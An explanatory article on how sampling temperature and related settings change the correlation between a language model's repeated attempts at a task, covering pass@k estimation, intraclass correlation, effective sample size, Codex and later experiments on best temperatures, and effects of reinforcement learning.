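# How temperature and sampling methods change the correlation between a model's repeated attempts

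## What repeated attempts are and what it means for them to be correlated

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, and in ordinary use it picks each piece partly by chance, so the same task sent twice will usually get two different answers. Developers take advantage of this variation by having a model try a programming or mathematics problem dozens or thousands of times, running every answer through an automatic checker and keeping one that passes. Evaluators do much the same to learn what a model can do, but they count the passes. An attempt is one complete output for a task, which the checker marks as a success or a failure.

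Making many attempts at a task is more useful when the attempts contain different mistakes, because some attempt is then more likely to avoid them all. If a hundred attempts all contain the same mistake, an evaluator learns hardly more from them than from one, and the developer still has no solution. The person running the model has some control over how much the attempts differ, mainly through a setting called temperature, but also through other rules for picking the next piece of text and through changes to the wording of the task or the plan behind the answer. However, changes that make attempts differ more also tend to make the average attempt worse.

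### What temperature does to one token and to a whole answer

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again from the longer text. Temperature, written T, enters at the conversion. The model divides every score s by T first:

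P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which is where the name comes from. The table below uses a vocabulary of three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Its last column gives the chance that two separate attempts pick the same token at this step, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 | Two attempts agree |
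|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

A token's probability depends only on the gaps between its score and the other tokens' scores. At temperature T, a token that scores one point higher than another is exp(1/T) times as likely to be drawn, which is about 7.4 times at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times at T = 2. Raising the temperature makes the most likely token less dominant but never changes the order of the tokens. Many systems also truncate the distribution, setting the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before the draw.

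At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the model always takes the token with the highest score. In principle, every attempt at a task then produces the same text, but engineers at the job-search company Indeed point out that differences in hardware, in how a server batches requests and in how the programming interface behaves can change the output even at temperature zero.

Drawing one token from a flatter distribution does little harm, but an answer consists of hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a rise in randomness that is barely visible in one sentence can ruin a long program. Suppose each token has a 0.999 chance of not ruining the answer. The chance that 100 tokens in a row are all sound is then 0.999^100, or about 0.90. If a higher temperature lowers the chance per token to 0.99, the chance for all 100 falls to about 0.37. This calculation is crude, because most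 unusual tokens are harmless and a model can sometimes correct a mistake later in the answer.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects success on individual tasks. They ran four models on questions in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically with 1,500 attempts per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The success rate p is the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds under given settings, and its curve over temperature is the task's temperature profile. In nearly all the profiles, the success rate either starts at 1 and falls as temperature rises, or starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls. The success rate at T = 0 has to be 0 or 1 because, without outside randomness, the model always writes the same answer at that temperature, and the answer is either right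 or wrong. At very high temperatures the output approaches random text and the success rate approaches zero.

### Success over several attempts

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt and its k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average of this probability over the tasks in a benchmark, a fixed collection of test problems, is pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. The paper includes three example problems, on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is nearly 1 for the first problem, 0.84 for the second and 0.05 for the third. With a hundred attempts, the probability for the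 third rises to 0.39.

An evaluator does not know p and has to estimate it. The obvious method is to run n attempts, count c successes and put c/n into the formula in place of p. This gives a result that is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a curve that bends upward, and errors in the estimate of p push its average up. Chen and colleagues therefore use another estimator:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

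Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts, drawn from the n the evaluator ran, that contain no success. With five attempts and one success, six of the ten possible pairs contain no success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.4. The obvious method would give 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The average over all groups is unbiased because any group of k attempts out of the n is as good a sample as k new attempts. Chen and colleagues ran 200 attempts per task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100, and found that the best temperature rises with k.

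### Independent at one task, correlated across a benchmark

People use "correlated attempts" to describe two different facts, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what a run of failures means.

Suppose an evaluator runs a model many times on one task, with the same prompt and settings but new random numbers each time, and no attempt has access to the text of another. The attempts are then independent given the task. One failure does not change the chance of the next, and two attempts both fail with probability exactly (1 − p)², where p is the model's success rate on the task. Independent attempts can still fail many times in a row. On the Codex problem with a success rate of 0.005, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.61 because every attempt has the same low chance of success.

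Suppose one of the three Codex problems is drawn at random, without revealing which. The first attempt fails with probability 0.64. A failure makes it more likely that the problem is a hard one, so the probability that a second attempt also fails rises to 0.88. Outcomes are therefore correlated across the benchmark, even though they are independent on each problem. This greatly lowers pass@10. The mean success rate is 0.36, and if every problem had that rate, ten attempts would solve 99 percent of them. The actual average is 63 percent, because extra attempts add little on the easy problem and mostly fail on the hard one.

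Software engineers encountered correlated failures long before language models. Builders of critical systems hoped that several programs written by separate teams would rarely fail on the same input. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey of the field, credits Eckhardt and Lee with a statistical model of such joint failures in 1985. In their account, programs fail together even when the teams have no contact, because the teams find the same inputs difficult. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in programs written by AI agents, with 429 coincident failures in a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

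### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. Write m for the mean success rate over the tasks of a benchmark. A single attempt at a randomly drawn task is then a success with probability m, and its outcome, counted as 1 or 0, has variance m(1 − m). Part of that variance exists because tasks differ in success rate, and the remainder is luck within a task. So

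ρ = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

where Var(p) is the variance of the success rates over tasks. When all tasks have the same success rate, ρ is 0. When every task has a rate of either 0 or 1, ρ is 1 and all attempts at a task end alike.

From ρ follows the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that n attempts at one task are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to a model's attempts. The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish used it for interviews with several members of one household. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

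A benchmark of two tasks illustrates how temperature can change the correlation. Suppose that at T = 0 the model always solves one task and always fails the other. The mean success rate is 0.5 and the variance of the rates is 0.25, so ρ is 0.25/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1. Ten attempts at a task are equivalent to one independent attempt, and pass@10 is 0.50, the same as pass@1, because the other nine attempts repeat the first. Now suppose that at some higher temperature the success rates are 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.4 and the variance of the rates is 0.04, so ρ is 0.04/(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.17. Ten attempts are then equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.167), or about four, independent attempts. Pass@10 rises to 0.95, the average of 1 − 0.4^10 and 1 − 0.8^10, even though pass@1 falls to 0.40.

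"Worth four" means only that ten attempts at one randomly drawn task estimate the benchmark's mean success rate as precisely as one attempt at each of four separately drawn tasks. It does not justify setting k = 4 in the formula for pass@k. With the mean rate of 0.4, that would give 1 − 0.6^4 = 0.87, when the true value is 0.95. Bay and Yearick stress that the ceiling 1/ρ limits the estimate of a mean, while the chance of at least one success keeps rising with every attempt at any task whose success rate is above zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly warns that in safety tests the effective sample size is an approximation about variance, so an evaluator who saw no harmful output should not use it as a count of trials in an exact confidence bound. The direction of the error is still clear, because correlation makes a result of zero events more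 likely than the plain count of trials suggests.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make scores vary less from run to run. His example uses true/false questions that the model answers in one token. At T = 1, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them, so the correlation ρ between attempts at the same question is 1/3, and any number of those attempts is worth at most three independent ones. At T = 0, every rate above 1/2 becomes 1 and every other rate becomes 0. The variance within questions falls to 0, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce it. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, runs at temperature 0 barely vary. Counting them as independent would raise the sample size from 225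 scenarios to 6,750 runs and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

### Measured values

Bay and Yearick estimated both kinds of dependence from logs that other researchers had released. In one log, two Llama-3 models made 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. The correlation due to differences between problems was between 0.41 and 0.61, depending on the model and benchmark, so for estimating the mean, 10,000 attempts at one problem were equivalent to about two independent attempts. In another log, a small Llama model at T = 0.8 made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems in each of five separate sessions, which let Bay and Yearick test whether a problem's success rate drifts between sessions. The correlation due to this drift was only about 0.0007, as expected if attempts are independent given the task.

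ρ depends only on whether each attempt succeeds or fails. In the same log, the 256 attempts at a typical problem produced the equivalent of about thirteen different final answers, weighted by how often each occurred. Attempts can therefore differ in their answers, and even more in their wording, while all of them fail. A claim that a setting increases diversity means little unless the reader knows what the researchers compared.

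Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured ρ for models used as graders, which is now a common use of repeated attempts. Seven models, of 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether responses to reasoning questions were correct, and people had already labelled every response. Each model rated each of 250 items ten times under each of three versions of the prompt, at T = 0.7 with nucleus sampling, for a total of 52,500 ratings. On a set of 150 items, half of them correct responses, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Qwen3-1.7B had the lowest ρ under the benchmark's standard prompt, and even for that model, ten more ratings would raise the figure only from 1.81 to 1.89.

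Zhang and Martinez computed these values separately for correct and incorrect responses, so the values do not merely reflect that models accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Even among responses of one kind, models repeat the same error on some items. Zhang and Martinez conclude that ratings are not independent given the true label. The ratings can still be independent given the task, because the true label contains much less information than the item itself. Their statistical model, the beta-binomial, allows for both. It gives each item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1), and treats the ten ratings as independent once that probability is fixed. When ρ is high, most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

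Unanimous ratings are much less reliable when the ratings are correlated. With an error rate of 0.2 and independent ratings, all ten would be wrong on about one item in ten million. With the same error rate and a ρ of 0.7, the beta-binomial model predicts that all ten would be wrong on about 8 percent of items. Zhang and Martinez also fitted a model that ignores the correlation. Its 95 percent intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the value from the human labels in all 42 combinations of grader, prompt and item set. With the beta-binomial, 90 percent of the intervals on the balanced items contained that value. The study used only one temperature, so its results don't show how much a higher one would have lowered ρ.

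### One setting for all attempts, or several

So far, every attempt at a task has used the same settings. An operator who has two settings available and doesn't know which suits the task can combine them in more than one way, and the choice affects how often the attempts fail together. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a task where its success rate is 0.1 under one setting and 0.3 under the other.

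In the shared scheme, the operator tosses a coin once and uses the setting it selects for both attempts. The two settings fail with probability 0.9 and 0.7, so the chance that both attempts fail is the average of 0.9² and 0.7², which is 0.65. If the operator tosses again before each attempt, each fails independently with probability 0.8, and both fail with probability 0.64. If the operator uses each setting once, both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The average success rate per attempt is 0.2 in all three schemes. With ten attempts, the chances that all fail are 0.19, 0.11 and 0.10, so most of the added risk in the shared scheme comes from the chance that one toss assigns the worse setting to every attempt.

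The order holds in general. Write q₁ to q_k for the failure rates of k settings on one task:

average of the qᵢ^k ≥ (average of the qᵢ)^k ≥ q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k

The left-hand quantity is for the shared scheme, the middle one for the fresh scheme, and the right-hand one for the spread scheme. The left-hand inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of an upward-bending function is at least the function of the average. Bay and Yearick use the same step to show that correlation always lowers pass@k at a given mean success rate. The right-hand inequality holds because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. For two or more attempts, all three quantities are equal only if every setting has the same failure rate on the task. Orly and colleagues use the product on the right to compute total failure over several temperatures.

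Spreading attempts across the two settings beats drawing them independently from the same mixture. Without knowledge of its setting, each attempt fails with probability 0.8, but the two fail together less often than 0.8² because if one uses the worse setting, the other must use the better one. Littlewood and Miller published a model with the same result for software in 1989. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) explains that, under their model, programs that developers deliberately make in different ways can do better together than programs that fail independently.

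Mixing settings does not always help. An operator who knew that the setting with success rate 0.3 was the better one would use it for both attempts, and both would fail with probability 0.49, compared with 0.63 if each setting were used once. Mixing can help when different tasks favour different settings. If the two success rates are swapped on a second task, using either setting for every attempt gives an average chance of 0.65 that both attempts at a task fail. Using each setting once per task lowers that chance by two percentage points, to 0.63.

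## Codex in 2021 and the best temperature for each number of attempts

The rule that more attempts call for a higher temperature goes back to the Codex paper. Chen and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had learned from public code on GitHub, which contains solutions to many existing problems. Each problem consists of the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. An attempt succeeds if the finished function passes all the problem's tests, 7.7 on average. Chen and colleagues always used nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 0.95, so the model drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability and could not pick the rarest tokens at any temperature.

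The 200 attempts per problem were enough to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100, because the estimator uses the same counts of successes for each k. Chen and colleagues plotted pass@k against k for each temperature. High temperatures did better when k was large. They found the best temperature for each k from the upper hull of the curves, which follows whichever curve is highest at that k.

In the earlier two-task benchmark, pass@k at T = 0 is 0.50 for every k. At the higher temperature, where the tasks have success rates of 0.6 and 0.2, pass@k is 0.40 for one attempt and 0.60 for two. The hull therefore follows the T = 0 curve at k = 1 and the higher-temperature curve from k = 2 onwards.

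For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Chen and colleagues say the best temperature probably rises because attempts vary more at higher temperatures, and pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of the k attempts is correct. However, when attempts are independent, the chance of solving a task in k attempts depends only on k and the success rate of a single attempt. More varied programs can therefore raise pass@k only if they raise that success rate on some tasks, in practice those that the model nearly always fails at low temperature. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for the rise.

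A score at one fixed temperature understates what a model can do at some values of k, and the shortfall can differ between models, which complicates comparisons. On APPS, a second set of programming problems, Chen and colleagues reported pass@k for values of k from 1 to 1,000, all at a temperature of 0.6, and noted that a lower temperature could have improved pass@1.

### Codex-S and the narrower distribution

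Chen and colleagues then trained Codex further on correct solutions to programming contest problems and to problems built from functions in open-source projects. The best temperature for the resulting model, Codex-S, was slightly higher than for Codex at every k above 1. They used T = 0 for its pass@1 and T = 1 for its pass@100. They suggest that the higher temperatures may compensate for a narrower distribution.

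Such compensation would work through the temperature formula, in which token probabilities depend on the gaps between scores, divided by T. If further training doubled every gap, the new model at T = 1 would have the same probabilities as the old model at T = 0.5. Every best temperature would double, and the best pass@k would stay the same.

Codex-S does not fit this simple account. Its best temperature for a single attempt was 0, below the 0.2 that was best for the 679M Codex model, although the difference in success between those two settings may be small. Averaged over model sizes, Codex-S beat the corresponding Codex by 6.5 percentage points on pass@1 and by 15.1 on pass@100. The further training must therefore have moved probability towards correct programs as well as sharpening the distribution. The larger gain at a hundred attempts means that any narrowing did not stop the model from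 finding rare solutions, at least at a higher temperature.

### One prompt at five temperatures

In *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022) varied the prompt and temperature of a later Codex model, code-davinci-002. They sampled 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem for each combination of prompt and temperature, without nucleus truncation. With the original prompt and the default temperature of 1, pass@1 was 22.44 percent and pass@100 was 98.78 percent.

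The combination with the best pass@1 used T = 0 and an altered prompt. The researchers added the word "Complexity" to the end of the problem description and left the comment open, so Codex continued the comment before writing any code. This raised pass@1 to 52.67 percent. But the share of problems solved in a hundred attempts was only 56.10 percent, about 43 points lower than in the default configuration.

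That comparison changes two things at once. The paper also gives results for the altered prompt at other temperatures, which makes it possible to separate them:

| Temperature | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.67 | 55.60 | 56.10 |
| 0.2 | 49.99 | 72.51 | 85.98 |
| 0.4 | 46.50 | 78.03 | 91.46 |
| 0.6 | 43.02 | 81.85 | 96.95 |
| 1 | 22.85 | 70.69 | 96.34 |

At T = 1 the altered prompt reached a pass@100 of 96.34 percent, so about 40 of the 43 lost points are due to temperature and only two or three to the prompt. Most of the loss occurs between T = 0 and T = 0.2, where raising the temperature lowers pass@1 by less than three points and raises pass@100 by thirty. The default of T = 1 is too high for this prompt even with many attempts, because T = 0.6 does better at one and ten attempts and about equally well at a hundred, where the gap of 0.61 points is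 a single problem. At T = 0, pass@100 was still 3.4 points higher than pass@1, so the output was presumably not quite repeatable.

The best temperature also depends on the prompt. For most of the prompts that Döderlein and colleagues plotted, pass@100 was highest at temperatures of around 0.6 to 0.8. When they replaced the function's name with a random string, the best temperature for both ten and a hundred attempts was 1.

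### Where the peak lies for different models

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) carried out a broader survey in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*. They tested 13 models on 200 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and 13 on 100 short programming problems from MBPP, with 256 attempts per problem at each temperature. They computed pass@k for programming and mainly used majority voting for mathematics, which takes the most common answer among the attempts as the final answer.

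For a fixed number of attempts, accuracy rose with temperature to a single peak and then declined. Accuracy changed little near the peak, so Du and colleagues report a range for each model that includes every temperature with accuracy within two percentage points of the best. In their comparison of three Mistral models, the middle of this range rose with the number of attempts, but only slowly beyond 32. The temperature is therefore worth reconsidering when an operator goes from one attempt to thirty, but can mostly stay the same from a hundred to two hundred.

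Voting favours somewhat lower temperatures than pass@k does, since voting fails when the right answer appears among the attempts but is rare. On the same mathematics problems, the midpoint of the best temperature range averaged 0.68 for voting and 0.78 for pass@k, which needs only one correct attempt.

Results from three Mistral models, each with 7 billion parameters, are also relevant to the guess about Codex-S. The best temperatures were lowest for the base model, which had learned only from general text, higher for the version trained to follow instructions, and highest for the version trained on mathematics solutions. With 128 attempts, the best ranges were 0.3 to 0.7, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.5 to 1.5, respectively. Accuracy at a temperature of 0.7 was within two points of the best for all three models, and specialised training mostly allowed the temperature to be raised further without losing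 accuracy.

Du and colleagues measured how narrow a model's distribution is by its token-level entropy, averaged over the positions in an answer. The entropy at each position is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. For a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.44 at T = 0.5 and 0.83 at T = 1. Across the models, entropy at T = 0.5 had a correlation of −0.895 with the middle of the best temperature range on MATH and −0.777 on MBPP. Models with narrower distributions tended to have higher best temperatures, as Chen and colleagues had supposed. Du and colleagues recommend about 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained on the task and 0.5 to 0.7 for general ones.

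### Choosing a temperature without labelled answers

Finding the peak by trial requires problems with known answers. Du and colleagues propose a method, TURN, that needs only the model's own token probabilities:

1. Have the model write answers to the task at T = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. Compute the average token entropy at each temperature and take its logarithm.
3. Find the temperature at which the curve of the logarithm changes from bending downward to bending upward. From there on, entropy grows faster than exponentially.
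4. Use that temperature for majority voting, and add 0.1 if one correct attempt is enough.

The method relies on a sudden jump in entropy, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the answers have started to degrade. Higher temperature flattens any distribution, so some increase is automatic. To measure that increase, they fixed the text to what the model writes at T = 0 and recomputed the entropy on that text at higher temperatures. The entropy stayed low, so most of the jump must come from changes in the text itself, where one odd token makes the following ones less predictable.

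They reproduce the jump in a toy simulation with ten proper next tokens, whose scores lie around 0, and 30,000 improper ones with a score of −10. If the ten proper tokens all scored exactly 0, the chance that the first token is improper would be about six in a million at T = 0.5, 0.2 percent at T = 0.7 and 12 percent at T = 1. After an improper token, the simulation raises the chance p of another to 1 − (1 − p)^α, where α is greater than 1. After a proper token, it lowers the chance again, but never below its starting value. The share of improper tokens stays small up to a certain temperature and then rises quickly.

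TURN's choice fell within the best range for 12 of the 13 models on MATH and 11 of the 13 on MBPP. Those counts slightly overstate how well it did, since some of the ranges are very wide. A stricter comparison is with the best single temperature for all models. On MATH that was 0.7, which lost an average of 0.8 percent of accuracy relative to each model's own best temperature, while TURN lost 0.3 percent. On MBPP the best single temperature was 0.9, which lost 0.9 percent, while TURN lost 0.5 percent. Without the extra 0.1 in the last step, which Du and colleagues had set using MATH, TURN would have lost 1.1 percent on MBPP. The advantage over a sensible fixed temperature is small, but finding that temperature requires labelled problems, and TURN worked nearly as well with only 40 sampled answers. TURN doesn't take the number of attempts into account, so its choice of temperature applies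 to large numbers of attempts, and the tests used 128.

### Harder problems, and a limit near 0.7

The best single temperature for a benchmark is a compromise between its problems. *CarBoN* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) instead fits a temperature to each problem. The method samples half of the attempts at T = 0.8 and scores them with a reward model, a separate model that grades the steps of a solution. It then computes the temperature that would make the top quarter of those answers most likely, along with a correction to the token scores, and uses both for the remaining attempts. On 500 mathematics problems in five difficulty levels, the fitted temperature rose from the easiest level to the hardest for all four models tested. It also rose with the total number of attempts.

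This agrees with the Codex result but is weaker evidence than it looks. The method fits the temperature to the wording of high-scoring answers and never checks whether a higher temperature would solve more problems. High-scoring answers to hard problems vary more, which raises the fitted temperature even if a higher temperature would not help. When Tang and colleagues used the fitted temperature without correcting the scores, accuracy at 256 attempts did not improve, going from 50.8 to 50.6 percent for a small Llama model and from 76.8 to 76.6 percent for a small Qwen model. With the correction, the figures were 51.8 and 77.8 percent. These accuracies are for one final answer chosen with the reward model's help, so pass@k could have improved without changing them.

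In *S\**, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured whether at least one attempt succeeded on recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Success improved as temperature rose from 0.2 to 0.7, but it was no better at 0.95, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct did worse at 0.95 than at 0.7. They ran each experiment once, so small differences between 0.7 and 0.95 may be noise. They also sampled without a nucleus cut-off, so the rarest tokens were still available at 0.95. The 2021 Codex experiment, where 0.8 was best for a hundred attempts, used a cut-off that removed those tokens.

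These results could also depend on which problems the benchmark contains. The theory in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* predicts that the best temperature for pass@k will stay the best under almost any change in the weights of the questions, and more reliably as k grows. The paper tests this by reweighting the questions at random and measuring how much performance the chosen temperature then loses, for k = 4, 32, 128 and 512.

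### Reinforcement learning

Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. This can make the output less varied, as the further training of Codex-S may have done. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained this way. On AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained version had an output entropy of 0.22 at T = 0.6 and needed T = 0.9 to reach 0.47, roughly the base model's entropy at T = 0.6. The base model's accuracy fell above T = 1, while the trained version's stayed fairly stable across temperatures, so here too the temperature could be raised further for the model with less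 varied output.

Matching the entropy does not necessarily restore the lost alternatives. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports pass@256 for a Qwen3-4B model after reinforcement learning, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 58.25 percent at T = 0.4, 61.40 percent at 0.6 and 59.10 percent at 0.8. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.8 did not help even with 256 attempts, but the differences amount to only three or four problems, and no higher temperature was tested.

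The same paper also combined the trained model with its base model. The combination sampled from the base model when the two agreed on the next token and took the trained model's top choice when they disagreed. At T = 0.6 this reached 67.50 percent, six points above the trained model's best result. The base model's distribution evidently still contained useful variety that the trained model did not recover at any of the three temperatures.

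Other reasoning models work at much higher temperatures. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested Polaris-4B-Preview, which was also made from Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, at its recommended temperature of 1.4. On the 2025 AIME problems, it outperformed Qwen3-4B however many attempts both models made, and the base model matched it only when the base model's attempts covered several temperatures. Two models of the same size and family can therefore work best at very different temperatures, and an operator can't infer the right one just from knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement learning. Part of the contrast may come from the tests' length limits, which were 8,192 tokens of output in one and a context of 96,000 tokens in the other.

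Some of the variation may come from the training temperature. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) ran the same stage of reinforcement learning at 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0, and 0.85 gave the best result on all four benchmark scores. At 0.6, the model explored too little. At 1.0, its attempts were more varied at first, but so few succeeded that it fell back on safe choices, its token scores grew more uneven and its entropy dropped. The paper offers this as a conjecture. If it is right, training at a high temperature can leave a model with less varied attempts than training at a moderate one.

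The best temperature also depends on how a model became narrow. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) studies a form of training that only lowers entropy and doesn't use correct answers. Models trained this way got steadily worse on four sets of mathematics problems as the sampling temperature rose, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning often got better. According to the paper, entropy minimisation strengthens whichever token was already on top, so taking the top token every time works well. Reinforcement learning promotes tokens that lead to correct answers, but many of them remain in the middle of the ranking, where the model seldom draws them unless the temperature is higher. These scores are averages over attempts, so they are weak evidence about pass@k at large k, but they show that low entropy alone doesn't imply a high best temperature.

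Low entropy doesn't imply a small gain from further attempts either. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods for a looped language model, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times. GRPO, which is widely used, rewards the final answer, and the other method also rewards the intermediate states. The second method produced lower entropy than GRPO, but at T = 0.6 its pass@k rose more steeply with k on all four mathematics benchmarks, most clearly on the two hardest. The comparison used only that temperature, so the GRPO model might have caught up at a higher one.

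## Why the best temperature rises, and when it falls

For a single task with independent attempts, the best temperature does not depend on the number of attempts, k. For any k, the chance of at least one success increases with p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so the temperature that maximizes p is always best. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) states this explicitly. The usual explanation for the rise, given by both Du and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, is that variety helps when there are many attempts, but this does not apply to a single task with independent attempts.

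Suppose a task has a success rate of 0.05 at T = 0.2 and 0.04 at T = 0.8. The probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 0.994 at the lower temperature and 0.983 at the higher one. The lower temperature does better even if all its failures are identical and the failures at T = 0.8 are all different.

Slocum and colleagues also found that, with 128 attempts, 30 to 40 percent of a model's solutions duplicated an earlier one, which they call a major source of inefficiency. But independent attempts can't avoid earlier answers, so a setting that reduces duplicates doesn't help if it only shifts probability to other wrong answers.

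The best temperature for a benchmark can still change, because tasks respond differently to temperature. In the two-task benchmark from the background section, one task did best at T = 0 and the other at the higher temperature. Extra attempts didn't change the best temperature for either task, only how much each task counted in the average.

### Easy and hard problems at two temperatures

Slocum and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO, which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The model made 128 attempts at each of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They called a problem easy if a related model needed at most four attempts to solve it, medium if it needed 5 to 64, and hard if it needed more. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

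| Problems | One attempt, T = 1 | One attempt, T = 1.1 | 128 attempts, T = 1 | 128 attempts, T = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.18 | 26.40 | 98.80 | 98.51 |
| Medium | 8.95 | 6.06 | 85.30 | 80.17 |
| Hard | 1.43 | 1.24 | 48.75 | 54.07 |

The higher temperature lowered the easy group's score by almost eight percentage points with one attempt, but by only 0.3 with 128, because the model had so many chances at each easy problem that a lower success rate per attempt hardly mattered. The hard group gained more than five points. According to Slocum and colleagues, the best temperature rises with the number of attempts because an operator can then give up some success on easy problems in exchange for a little more on hard ones. This works only up to a point, since T = 1.2 did worse than T = 1 in every group and at every number of attempts reported.

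They also argue, mistakenly, that by Jensen's inequality a temperature that makes success rates vary more between problems can raise the average. The inequality in fact implies that, at a given mean success rate, more variation between problems lowers pass@k. Changsu Jeong makes this objection in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, and Bay and Yearick's result implies it too.

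The hard group in the table also fits the corrected version. If every hard problem had the group's mean success rate, the model would solve 84 percent of them within 128 attempts at T = 1 and 80 percent at T = 1.1. It actually solved 49 and 54 percent. The shortfall shrank from 35 points to 26, so the higher temperature must have made the success rates more even. Some problems that the model almost never solved at T = 1 became easier, and others that it had solved more often became harder.

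### How the weight moves to hard tasks

Jeong, an independent researcher, used the asymmetry to derive a theorem about when the best temperature must rise. The July 2026 preprint contains no experiments on models. It assumes that attempts are independent given the task, that they all use the same temperature, and that the checker never errs.

The argument starts with a small increase in temperature. Write p′ for the rate at which a task's success rate changes as the temperature rises. Differentiating pass@k gives

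change in pass@k = k × average over tasks of (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p′

For a single attempt, the factor (1 − p)^(k − 1) is 1, so a one-point gain counts equally on every task. For ten attempts, the factor is 0.91 when a task's success rate is 0.01, and 0.002 when it is 0.5. A small gain on the harder task then counts more than 450 times as much as an equally small loss on the easier one.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the same weighting in training. Training a model to maximise pass@k directly gives the most weight to tasks that the model usually fails. All tasks share the model's parameters, so improving some can make others worse, and pass@1 may fall. Tasks in a benchmark conflict in a similar way when they share a single temperature.

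Jeong next replaces p′ with a proportional change. Let m = p′/p, so that a task going from 1 percent to 1.1 percent has gained 10 percent. The formula becomes

change in pass@k = k × average over tasks of p(1 − p)^(k − 1) × m

The new weight, p(1 − p)^(k − 1), is largest when p = 1/k. Much easier tasks are almost certain to be solved anyway, and much harder ones will probably stay unsolved. Orly and colleagues get the same scale by finding where one extra attempt adds most. They calculate that this gain stays above about a third of its maximum over a twenty-fold range of success rates, which for a hundred attempts runs from roughly 0.2 to 3 percent. Jeong cautions that tasks with p near 1/k decide the best temperature only if the benchmark has enough of them and their success rates respond to temperature.

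One more attempt multiplies each task's weight by 1 − p, where p is the task's success rate, so easy tasks lose a larger share of their weight than hard ones. The theorem requires that, at every temperature, raising the temperature further gives tasks that are currently harder a proportional gain at least as large as that of easier tasks, or a proportional loss no larger. This condition applies to averages over tasks with the same success rate. For example, a hard task that rises from 1 to 1.1 percent and an easy one that rises from 50 to 54 percent satisfy it, because their proportional gains are 10 and 8 percent, even though the easy task gained more percentage points.

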